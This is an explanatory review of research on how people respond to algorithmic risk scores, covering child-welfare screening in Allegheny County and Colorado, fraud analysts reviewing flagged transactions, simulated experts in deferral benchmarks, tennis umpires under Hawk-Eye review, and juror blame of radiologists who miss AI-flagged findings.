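Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A caseworker looks into the referral, recommends a decision and only then runs the tool. A supervisor decides after seeing both the recommendation and the score. In the first version, if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

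De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Screeners investigated about 45% in both periods, probably because the agency investigates as many families as its staff can handle. But the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that qualified for the mandatory label, or would have qualified if the tool had been in use, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

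The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores screeners saw, because database queries had returned zeros where a family had a real history. This accident is unusually valuable for research, since it would be unethical to run an experiment that gave screeners wrong scores for real children.

Screeners mostly did not follow the displayed score when an error had made it too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, because investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, and to only 15% of the other families they visited.

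Scores that were too high influenced screeners more than scores that were too low. When the displayed score was too high, screeners investigated about as often as when the same score was correct, except at the top of the scale. There, they investigated 66% of all referrals labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They resisted the wrong labels somewhat, but their rate for these referrals was still well above the overall 45%. Some of that gap may be justified, since a family wrongly scored at 18 may still be riskier than average.

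The correct scores are a little uncertain because De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated them later from records that had since changed. For example, an investigation can reveal that a different adult was the likely abuser, which could raise the recalculated score and make it look as if the tool had originally scored the family too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

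Screeners could catch errors because they could still open the original records, which held the family's correct history. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, a question that can't be answered with the Allegheny data.

### Racial gaps and workers who adjust for the score

Workers also compensated for scores that the software had calculated correctly. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated from two years of Allegheny data that the tool, deciding alone, would have sent Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The gap was 9 points in the decisions made by workers, who saw the same scores.

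In interviews, workers told Cheng and colleagues that they weighed the whole referral and allowed for information the tool lacked. They were worse than the tool at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, but they also had to judge whether a report called for a visit now. A family can have a high risk of losing a child within two years without needing a visit today. A deferral policy that treats removal as the right answer would count many of these decisions as mistakes, just as one trained on reoffending would penalise judges for leniency towards the young.

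*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the workers' decisions before and after they had the tool, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, mostly for neglect. Before the tool, workers investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals from home within three months also shrank by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Two of the three researchers had built the tool under contract to the county, as the 2024 working paper of the same name discloses.

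The gap narrowed even though decisions moved closer to the score, which would have produced a 20-point gap if used alone. Most of the narrowing came from high-scoring referrals, where the software defaults to an investigation. Before the tool, workers investigated high-scoring Black children more often than white children with the same scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, investigations of referrals that qualified for the mandatory label rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. The default therefore seems to have narrowed the gap partly by leading workers to investigate white families they would not have investigated before.

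The comparison before and after the launch is valid only if nothing else changed the racial gap at the same time. Trends for Black and white children were similar before August 2016, which makes this more plausible. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues also used a control group, the abuse reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate regardless of score, and got a similar result.

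In a 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes interviews with screeners, some of whom felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. Few understood how it calculated a score, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. The county has since extended the defaults. By 2024, scores of 18 to 20 defaulted to an investigation if the household had a child under 16, and scores of 1 to 12 defaulted to no investigation if every child was at least seven. In both cases, the screener sees a notice instead of the score.

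### The randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new referrals. The team read each report aloud, and then one member looked up the family in the risk-scoring tool. The tool displayed scores only for a randomly chosen set of families, giving each child a score and showing the highest most prominently. The county set no default, and consulting the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

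The outcomes came from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The overall share of families investigated, about 30%, did not change.

The result for the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and much of it comes from a small number of children. Grimon and Mills found that showing screeners the score cut the share of children in the worst 1% of the index by about 60%. That is about 20 fewer children with extreme harm if the two groups were the same size. The researchers registered the separate kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the test on the worst 1%. In an earlier analysis, admissions for cancer and COVID-19, which an investigation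 should not affect, were the same in both groups, so there is no sign that families began to avoid hospitals.

An early version of the paper reported that teams that saw the score investigated fewer high-scoring children and more low-scoring ones than the control group did, as if they were reacting against the tool. This difference was small and only borderline significant (p = 0.098), and a later version traced it to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool. Without them, teams investigated children at each score level about equally often with and without the tool. The final version concludes that the teams moved investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without following the score mechanically.

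Two comparisons from an earlier analysis, which had a smaller sample but longer follow-up, support that conclusion. Among children the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was about 0.07 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, though this difference was only borderline significant. Among those they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases when the team had seen the score and 6% when it had not. The investigators did not use the score, so the difference probably comes from which families the teams sent them to.

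### How a score can help people who don't follow it

Grimon and Mills think the score drew the teams' attention to things it did not cover. The software had already summed up the family's history, so the team could spend more of the meeting on what had changed and who was looking after the child. The discussion notes fit this account. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody and more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", by about 4 points each.

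This evidence is suggestive at best. Grimon and Mills found no patterns in the notes with two general methods, and then grouped words according to their theory of how the tool might work. The increase in words about siblings and custody could also be due to chance (p = 0.059). It is more informative that almost all the benefit was in the harder referrals, where the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. A summary of the family's history should help most in these cases because the team has more to sort out.

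If this explanation is right, the teams changed where they directed their effort but not how much they made. Their meetings were not detectably longer or shorter. According to the Allegheny review, a similar tool cut the time per referral by about 5% in a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim records of team meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County. Some of the teams could see a risk score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score clashed with their own view, they dismissed it, saying that the tool put too much weight on the past or lacked context. A high score changed a decision only twice.

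Reliance on the score was close to zero in Douglas County, measured by how often teams said it changed their minds. But that measure would miss the effect that Grimon and Mills describe. A team might read a score, ask a better question about the mother's new partner and decide to investigate, without ever saying that the score changed its mind.

### Two more studies from 2026

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score next to the usual records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, seeing the score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

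The fall in later reports is encouraging but hard to interpret. A child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report, so fewer reports about that home would follow almost automatically. The placement may have protected the child as intended, but the fall in reports doesn't show whether the child would otherwise have come to harm. Hospital records, as used in Colorado, would be a more independent test.

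Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a software limitation let teams see the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions in the two sessions changed, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With scores available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often put the families they did investigate on a less intrusive track. Decisions on higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects were small and faded with time, as the effects of risk scores on judges did in Kentucky and Virginia.

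The fading has two possible causes, which call for different responses. Morning teams may have gone back to their old habits, or workers may have learned from the morning scores which kinds of history matter and applied this in the afternoon too. In the second case, the sessions would grow more alike even though the score still had an effect. The county staffs its sessions from one workforce, so some learning could have carried over. In the Colorado trial, the same teams judged families with and without scores, but Grimon and Mills found no sign that the benefit shrank over the trial's 17 months.

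### Why the results differ

| Place | Who sees the score, and when | Default | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny | Screener and supervisor, before any investigation | Investigate if the score is 18 or more | More high-scoring and fewer low-scoring families investigated |
| Colorado trial | Team, before any investigation | None | Same rates at each score, but less harm |
| Western county | Team, before any investigation | Advice only | Slightly fewer low-risk families investigated |
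| Northampton | Supervisor, choosing cases for closer scrutiny | Advice only | More services and placements for the highest-risk children |

The default explains much of the difference between Allegheny and Colorado. In Allegheny, a high score led to an investigation unless someone objected, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found the effects on racial gaps mainly among the referrals that the default covers. In signal detection terms, the default lowers the criterion for investigating high-scoring families, because the screener now needs a reason not to investigate. Albright found a similar effect in Kentucky, where advice changed judges' decisions more than the risk level alone did. But the default can't explain everything, because Allegheny's screeners also investigated fewer families with low and moderate scores, and at first the low-risk default covered only 4% of referrals.

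The stage of the decision probably matters too. Hotline screeners must decide whether the reported conduct legally amounts to abuse or neglect, and a score built from past records is little help with that. Colorado's agencies must investigate some reports with low scores and may not investigate some with high ones. A supervisor choosing which families need more scrutiny or support has more reason to consider long-term risk, which the score predicts. A high score can then lead directly to services, as it did in Northampton.

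The Colorado teams had no default to follow, and their decisions depended mainly on the new report. Under those conditions, the score could improve their choices without changing how often they investigated at any given score. An evaluator who checked only whether workers followed the score would have concluded that it had no effect.

### What a deferral policy would have learned from the control group

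In the Colorado trial, the control teams made their decisions without AI assistance. When they did not investigate children with a score of 20, among the highest, those children later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. A designer who saw this would probably have the software order an investigation for every such referral instead of leaving the decision to the teams.

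But teams that could see the score had largely stopped making this mistake. Among children with a score of 20 whom they did not investigate, later harm was 0.44 standard deviations lower than in the control group, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.07). Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating every child with a score of 20 would increase total investigations by about a fifth, for a comparatively modest gain.

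To see how the policy goes wrong, suppose that 100 children have a score of 20, that 30 of them will come to serious harm unless somebody investigates, and that missing one of those 30 is as bad as four needless investigations. Suppose also that the team investigates 40 children whether or not it sees the score, but chooses them better when it does.

| Who decides | Harmed children missed | Needless investigations | Total cost |
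| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team without the score | 15 | 25 | 4 × 15 + 25 = 85 |
| Software investigates everyone | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Team with the score | 9 | 19 | 4 × 9 + 19 = 55 |

A policy fitted to the unassisted decisions compares the team's 85 with the software's 70 and gives these referrals to the software. If the team can see the score, its figure falls to 55, so the team should keep these referrals. Checking how often the team investigates would not reveal the problem, because it investigates 40 children with or without the score. Seeing the score improves the team's discrimination, raising its detection rate from 50% to 70% and lowering its false alarm rate from 36% to 27%, so d′ goes from about 0.4 to 1.1.

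If the office hides the score from the team, the team's cost stays at 85 and the software is the better of the two options. Historical replay would then forecast the result correctly, but the office would have given up the arrangement with the lowest cost without measuring it. To find that arrangement, the designer needs decisions that teams made while seeing the score, like those Agarwal and colleagues collected from fact-checkers.

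The control group's decisions about Black children would also mislead someone designing a routing policy. In the earlier analysis, control teams investigated Black children with below-median scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, while teams that saw the score treated the two groups about alike. A policy fitted to the control group would send low-scoring Black children's referrals to the software to correct a bias that showing teams the score may already have removed. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the sizes of the original gap and the correction are very uncertain.

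## Fraud analysts reviewing flagged transactions

Fraud offices come closer to a deferral policy than courts or child-protection agencies do, because software decides most of their cases by itself. In alert review, the usual arrangement, a model scores every payment or account application and sends the suspicious ones to human analysts, who know that the model flagged everything in their queue.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe how a large online retailer chose which purchases its fraud analysts reviewed. A model gave each purchase a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approved everything below 500 (82.1% of purchases) and declined everything above 617 (3.2%). Analysts reviewed the purchases in between, plus some selected by the retailer's own rules. They could approve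 a purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer. Anti-money-laundering analysts face a similar choice. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), they decide whether an alert has an innocent explanation, needs a deeper investigation or should go into a report of suspicious activity.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) ran its tests on bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, compared with about 11% of those the model flagged. An analyst who knows this should need less evidence to judge a flagged application fraudulent than an ordinary one, just as a radiologist should for a deferred scan. Nobody appears to have measured whether real fraud analysts do this. That would take an experiment in which analysts judge the same files, sometimes as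 flagged cases and sometimes as ordinary ones.

### Three analysts, with and without the score

Two experiments tested what happens when professional analysts can also see the model's score. Both used the same retailer and the same three analysts, and both involved staff of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had the analysts judge 1,300 past purchases from the review band. They judged 200 from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that most raised or lowered the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 purchases in each condition and added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other useless ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

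| Experiment | What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest purchases refused | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jesus and colleagues, about half fraud | Data alone | 62.0% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| | Data and score | 51.0% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15% fraud | Data alone | 76.6% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
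| | Data and score | 82.2% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |
| | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored some of the lost accuracy, although that improvement could be due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and sham explanations did about as well as real ones.

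Analysts had some help from the model even in the "data alone" rows. Every purchase came from the model's queue, and the analysts were experienced users of the system, so they probably assumed that the model's score for each one had been inconclusive. The experiments therefore measure the effect of showing analysts a score after the model has chosen the cases.

### Why the conclusions changed

Jesus and colleagues had resampled the purchases so that about half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate for the review band, 15%. They suggest that analysts who expect little fraud will do badly on a set that is half fraud, and the decisions fit this. Analysts working from the data alone refused 25% of purchases in the set that was nearly half fraud and 22% in the set that was 15% fraud. The analysts seem to have applied their everyday standard to both sets.

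The fraud rate explains the difference in overall accuracy very well, but it doesn't explain why the effect of the score changed direction. If the detection and false alarm rates from the earlier experiment applied to a queue with 15% fraud, accuracy would be 77% with data alone and 72% with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues found almost exactly the same accuracy with data alone, but they found that the score raised accuracy by almost six points, whereas the adjusted rates imply a five-point loss.

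Part of the original loss came from an uneven split of fraudulent purchases between the groups. The published rates imply that 92 of the 200 purchases in the data-only group were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the group with scores. Analysts missed most frauds, so the group with more fraud would look worse. With equal shares of fraud, the loss with scores would have been about seven points instead of eleven, and a loss of that size could be due to chance in samples this small. By the later experiment, the analysts had also gained practice with scores and could escalate doubtful purchases instead of guessing.

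Amarasinghe and colleagues also judged success by the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions instead of by accuracy. They estimated that refusing an honest $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 on average, because the customer may not try another card and may not come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. The score mainly reduced refusals of honest customers, the cheaper mistake, while the share of frauds caught stayed at 49%. Lost revenue therefore fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the gain in accuracy was statistically significant.

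We can also use these costs to check the analysts' threshold. At 15% fraud, the break-even point β* is 0.85/0.15 × 80/300, or about 1.5. Analysts working from the data alone had a d′ of about 0.85, so their best criterion was c = +0.48. Their actual criterion was +0.46. The data are too rough to support so precise a match, and the team set some of the costs after talking to the analysts. Still, the result suggests that the analysts' caution about refusing customers suited their normal queue. With the score, d′ rose to about 1.2 and the best criterion fell to about +0.36, but the analysts' actual criterion rose to +0.60.

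### Effort and the order of the conditions

Most of the 28 seconds saved per purchase in the later experiment came from analysts escalating fewer cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the total for every escalation, to account for the senior analyst's work. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases with data alone and 2.2% with the score, which added 35 and 13 seconds to the average times. Without those penalties, the analysts' own time per purchase fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. In the earlier experiment, which had no option to escalate, the analysts' own time fell by 15 seconds.

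Neither team could separate the effect of the score from the effect of time. With only three analysts available, both ran the conditions in a fixed order, starting with data alone and ending with explanations. In the later experiment, analysts approved 72% of purchases with data alone, 81% with the score, and 82–86% with explanations, real or sham. The analysts may have become more lenient as the work went on, a possibility that shuffling the conditions would have tested.

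The experiment also left out things that affect analysts at work. In interviews, the analysts said managers often tell them what to prioritise, and the required speed changes at busy times such as Black Friday. They also normally get feedback on cases they got wrong. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than reviewing live purchases. An analyst's threshold may therefore change with the season and the manager even if the model stays the same.

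### Newer studies of alert reviewers

Research since then has mostly measured productivity. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products on security analysts who sort emails that users have reported as suspicious. Analysts who worked with the AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This is the clearest recent evidence that an AI changes where alert reviewers direct their effort. But some of the gain in speed came from the agent putting the likeliest attacks at the top of the queue, which would help even an analyst whose judgment stayed the same. The finding about "malicious" verdicts also doesn't show whether analysts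 would accept a wrong "harmless" verdict, which would be the more dangerous form of automation bias in this job.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. Three full-time analysts used it for a month, reading a language model's summary of each alert. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, and the analysts said the summaries reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. They also said they kept some alerts with low transaction values under observation for a few weeks instead of dismissing them. This suggests a lower threshold for pursuing an alert, though nobody compared their judgments on the same alerts with and without the summaries. If the analysts' own verdicts determined which alerts counted as worthwhile, persuasive summaries alone could have raised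 the share.

Tax inspectors do work similar to that of fraud analysts. In a field experiment in Senegal, published by the World Bank, inspectors chose half of the year's tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones they chose, and the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. The algorithm may have picked worse cases, or the inspectors may have put less work into cases they had not chosen. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

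*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) lists a controlled study of fraud reviewers as future work. The study would measure whether AI case summaries improve accuracy and speed, and whether reviewers rely on them too much. So the direct evidence on how a model's score changes fraud analysts' judgments is limited to three people at one retailer, who judged purchases from 2019.

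### Simulated analysts in deferral research

Deferral researchers rarely have real analysts' decisions to study. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) could find only two public datasets suitable for training a system that routes cases among several experts, and neither covered fraud. One had 4,374 chest X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets. So they built a benchmark in which 50 simulated analysts decide whether to accept bank account applications. The applications are also synthetic, but modelled on real ones.

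The simulation starts from the right answer for each application and flips it with some probability. For an analyst looking at a particular file, the chances of the two errors are

P(refuse an honest applicant) = σ(β₀ − α·s)

P(accept a fraudster) = σ(β₁ + α·s)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The constants β₀ and β₁ set how often the analyst makes each error on a typical file. The term s is a weighted sum of the applicant's details and the model's score, scaled by the size of the weights. A larger α makes the errors depend more on the file. Each analyst has their own weights, so one may react to many details and another to only a few.

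Suppose an analyst goes only by the score, with a negative weight on it, and has α = 4, β₀ = −1.5 and β₁ = 0. When a file's score is right at the model's alert threshold, this analyst refuses 18% of honest applicants and accepts 50% of fraudsters. When the score is halfway between the threshold and certain fraud, they refuse 38% of honest applicants and accept 27% of fraudsters.

The score has moved this analyst's threshold without changing their ability to tell fraudsters from honest applicants. Because s enters the two formulas with opposite signs, anything that makes a simulated analyst refuse more honest applicants also makes them catch more fraudsters. The log-odds of catching a fraudster minus the log-odds of refusing an honest applicant is −(β₀ + β₁), or 1.5 in the example, whatever the file or the score. These analysts therefore behave much like the contingent criterion model, and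 a machine's earlier check of the file can't make them careless.

FiFAR has four groups of analysts. "Standard" analysts use the model's score and about twelve other details on average. Compared with them, "unfair" analysts wrongly refuse older applicants more often, "sparse" analysts use fewer details, and "model agreeing" analysts rely much more on the score. The 2024 paper uses new teams of nine simulated analysts. For these, Alves and colleagues drew the weight on the score from a distribution centred on −2, so that every analyst would rely on the model to some degree. They chose their distributions to produce a plausible variety of people and did not fit them to the retailer's analysts.

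FiFAR's simulated analysts do not react to the routing policy, because the benchmark stores every analyst's answer to every application before any policy runs. It then uses those stored answers to test policies in 300 scenarios that vary how many cases go to people, how many analysts are absent and which groups make up the team. A real analyst might start refusing more applicants if a bank automated more of the easy applications and the share of fraud in the queue doubled, but a simulated analyst would still give the same answer to each application.

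The benchmark can test whether a deferral method learns which analysts follow the score, but not whether it copes with analysts who change because of the routing. Even when their behaviour is fixed, analysts who follow the score help less. On a combined measure of errors, where lower is better, the model alone scored 918. Sending its uncertain cases to randomly chosen standard analysts lowered this to between 731 and 742, but model-agreeing analysts lowered it only to about 815, presumably because these analysts repeated many of the model's mistakes. Methods that learned each analyst's habits did worse than random assignment when the team was mixed, though one did better when every analyst followed the score. Alves and colleagues suggest that analysts with one dominant influence are easier to predict. That advantage would last only as long as real analysts kept following the score to the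 same degree.

The benchmark avoids one weakness of historical replay because its training decisions represent analysts who work with the model rather than people who have never seen it. The decisions come from months when the alert system is already running and each alert goes to a random analyst. The 2024 method from Alves and colleagues can also use the score to predict whether an analyst will be right. In tests with the simulated teams, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They acknowledge that real analysts' behaviour may change over time, and the 2023 paper warns that simulated experts cannot replace real data in a working system.

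Tracking changes in an expert's accuracy would be an obvious next step, but Mou and colleagues tested their method for doing so on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, not fraud. Their method relies on a recent record of whether the expert was right. A fraud office gets that record late and with gaps, because a missed fraud may come to light only when the cardholder disputes the charge, and an honest customer whose purchase the analyst refused may shop elsewhere.

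## Blame and being overruled: tennis umpires and radiologists on trial

The fraud analysts' best threshold depended on what each mistake cost the retailer. The person who decides also faces personal consequences, such as a lawsuit or a public correction, and a record of the AI's judgment can change them.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease on a scan at p. Calling the scan abnormal costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and passing it costs p × C(miss). Calling it abnormal is therefore the cheaper choice when

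p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is ten times as bad for the radiologist as a false alarm, the radiologist will call a scan abnormal when the chance of disease is above a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. Now suppose the AI flags the scan and the hospital stores the flag, which a patient's lawyer could later show to a jury. If this makes a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. The radiologist will then also call flagged scans abnormal when the chance of disease is between 4.8% and 9.1%, although the hospital would still prefer to call them normal.

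With d′ = 2, doubling the penalty for a miss lowers c by ln 2 ÷ 2, or 0.35. A radiologist who started at c = 0 would then catch 91% of disease instead of 84%, but raise false alarms on 26% of healthy patients instead of 16%. A flag is also evidence of disease, so it raises p. A radiologist who recalls more flagged patients may therefore be responding to the evidence, to the fear of blame or to both. Tennis umpires are a cleaner test because the machine that can overrule them gives them no advice.

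### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye

Since 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments have been able to challenge an umpire's call. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten linked cameras, then estimates where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm, and a large screen shows the whole stadium the result. Umpires call the ball in or out before they see this result.

In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's singles matches at tournaments without Hawk-Eye review and 589 at tournaments with it, all played between 2005 and 2008. Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at both kinds of tournament, so the team could check the umpires' original calls. They inferred those calls from how play continued and from records of challenges.

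Umpires made no more mistakes when a machine could review their calls than when it could not. On balls that landed within 100 mm of a line (about one and a half ball widths), their mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a relative fall of about 8% that could be due to chance. There is no sign that umpires relaxed because a machine would catch their errors, as radiologists who expect a late alert might.

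The mix of mistakes did change, however.

| Where the ball landed | The possible mistake | Change in mistake rate under review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | Calling it in | +8.6 points |
| Up to 20 mm inside | Calling it out | −4.1 points |
| 20 to 40 mm inside | Calling it out | −7.7 points |

Umpires called "in" on 49.0% of the balls that landed within 20 mm of a line, up from 42.8%. The −4.1 could easily be due to chance, but the contrast between balls just outside and just inside the line probably isn't (p = 0.03). In an earlier version of the paper, Almog and colleagues found that umpires' calls switched from "out" to "in" about as sharply with review as without it as the landing point crossed the line. The umpires' threshold for calling a ball in seems to have moved, while their ability to tell in from out stayed the same.

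The most likely reason umpires lean towards calling balls in is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct. When an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge usually just gives the challenger the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so if it is overturned, the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute either choice.

Under review, umpires shifted towards wrongly calling balls "in", even though players' challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. If they had only wanted to be overruled less often, they should have shifted the other way. This suggests that they also cared about how unpleasant a reversal would be.

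The earlier version quantified that unpleasantness. In its model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncaught mistake is worth 0. An overruled mistake is worth 1, because the right call stands in the end, minus a penalty for being caught. The penalties that best fit the umpires' behaviour were 1.37 for a wrong "out" call and 0.90 for a wrong "in" call. Having a wrong "out" call overruled was therefore worse for an umpire than leaving it uncaught, by about 37% of the value of a correct call. For a wrong "in" call, the penalty nearly cancelled the benefit of having the mistake corrected.

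Almog and colleagues dropped this estimate from the current version, and there are good reasons not to rely on it. The calculation divides by the share of wrong calls that players challenged, which the earlier version put at 45% for wrong "out" calls. That is about double the share that challenges corrected, according to the current version. The calculation also attributes the whole shift to umpires' dislike of being overruled, although they could have learned from the reviews that they were calling too many good balls out.

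Umpires reacted more directly to being overruled within a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call, they became less likely to call later close balls in, and after it overturned an "out" call, they became more likely to. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was about nine points stronger per reversal. Umpires reacted less to reviews that upheld their calls. These comparisons are only suggestive, because players choose which calls to challenge.

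The comparison between tournaments has weaknesses too. Nearly all the tournaments without review took place earlier, so anything else that changed over those years could have contributed to the difference. When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast around the line fell from 14.5 points to 10.2 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). They also had no record of who the umpires were, so they could not track individuals.

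In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls, with an automated system giving the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 54% of which succeeded. The umpires' effective strike zone moved towards the machine's by more than the earlier trend predicted, while their consistency mostly continued to improve as before. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their decisions near the same edge of the zone, but this did not reliably last into the next game.

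As in tennis, the umpires' threshold changed more clearly than their skill. But the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, so umpires may have been following the new definition as much as avoiding correction. Lee and colleagues placed all twelve seasons on a common scale to allow for this, but acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

### What jurors make of an ignored flag

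Radiologists can be overruled in court years after they read a scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from 1995 showing that most malpractice suits against radiologists in one Illinois county concerned missed diagnoses. Leonard Berlin, who collected the data, observed that jurors can see an abnormality once somebody points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI flag strengthens the plaintiff's case because the software pointed out the abnormality in time.

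Bernstein, Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested this on 1,334 American adults in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

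| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI involved | 56% | 64–65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64–65% |
| AI missed it too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

In both cases, participants blamed the radiologist significantly more when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. An AI that also missed the abnormality did little to protect the radiologist from blame unless participants learned the AI's error rate.

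Telling participants the AI's error rates also reduced blame for radiologists who had disagreed with a correct AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* In the brain-bleed case, blame fell from 73% to 49% when participants were told that half of the AI's alarms were false, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

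These figures suggest that the doubling in the opening example is too large. If the personal cost of a miss rises in proportion to the chance of losing in court, a flag raises it by about 29% in the brain-bleed case. The radiologist's threshold then falls from 9.1% to 7.2%, not to 4.8%. By the same arithmetic, a "normal" result from an AI with a known low error rate would cut the cost of a miss by 40% and raise the threshold to about 14%. Such a radiologist would be less cautious about scans the AI had cleared, much as Virginia's judges became more lenient when they could cite a low score. But a flag may also make patients more likely to sue, and an experiment that starts with the lawsuit can't measure this.

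The team's second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), varied when the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan showed bleeding that an AI had correctly flagged but the radiologist had missed. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

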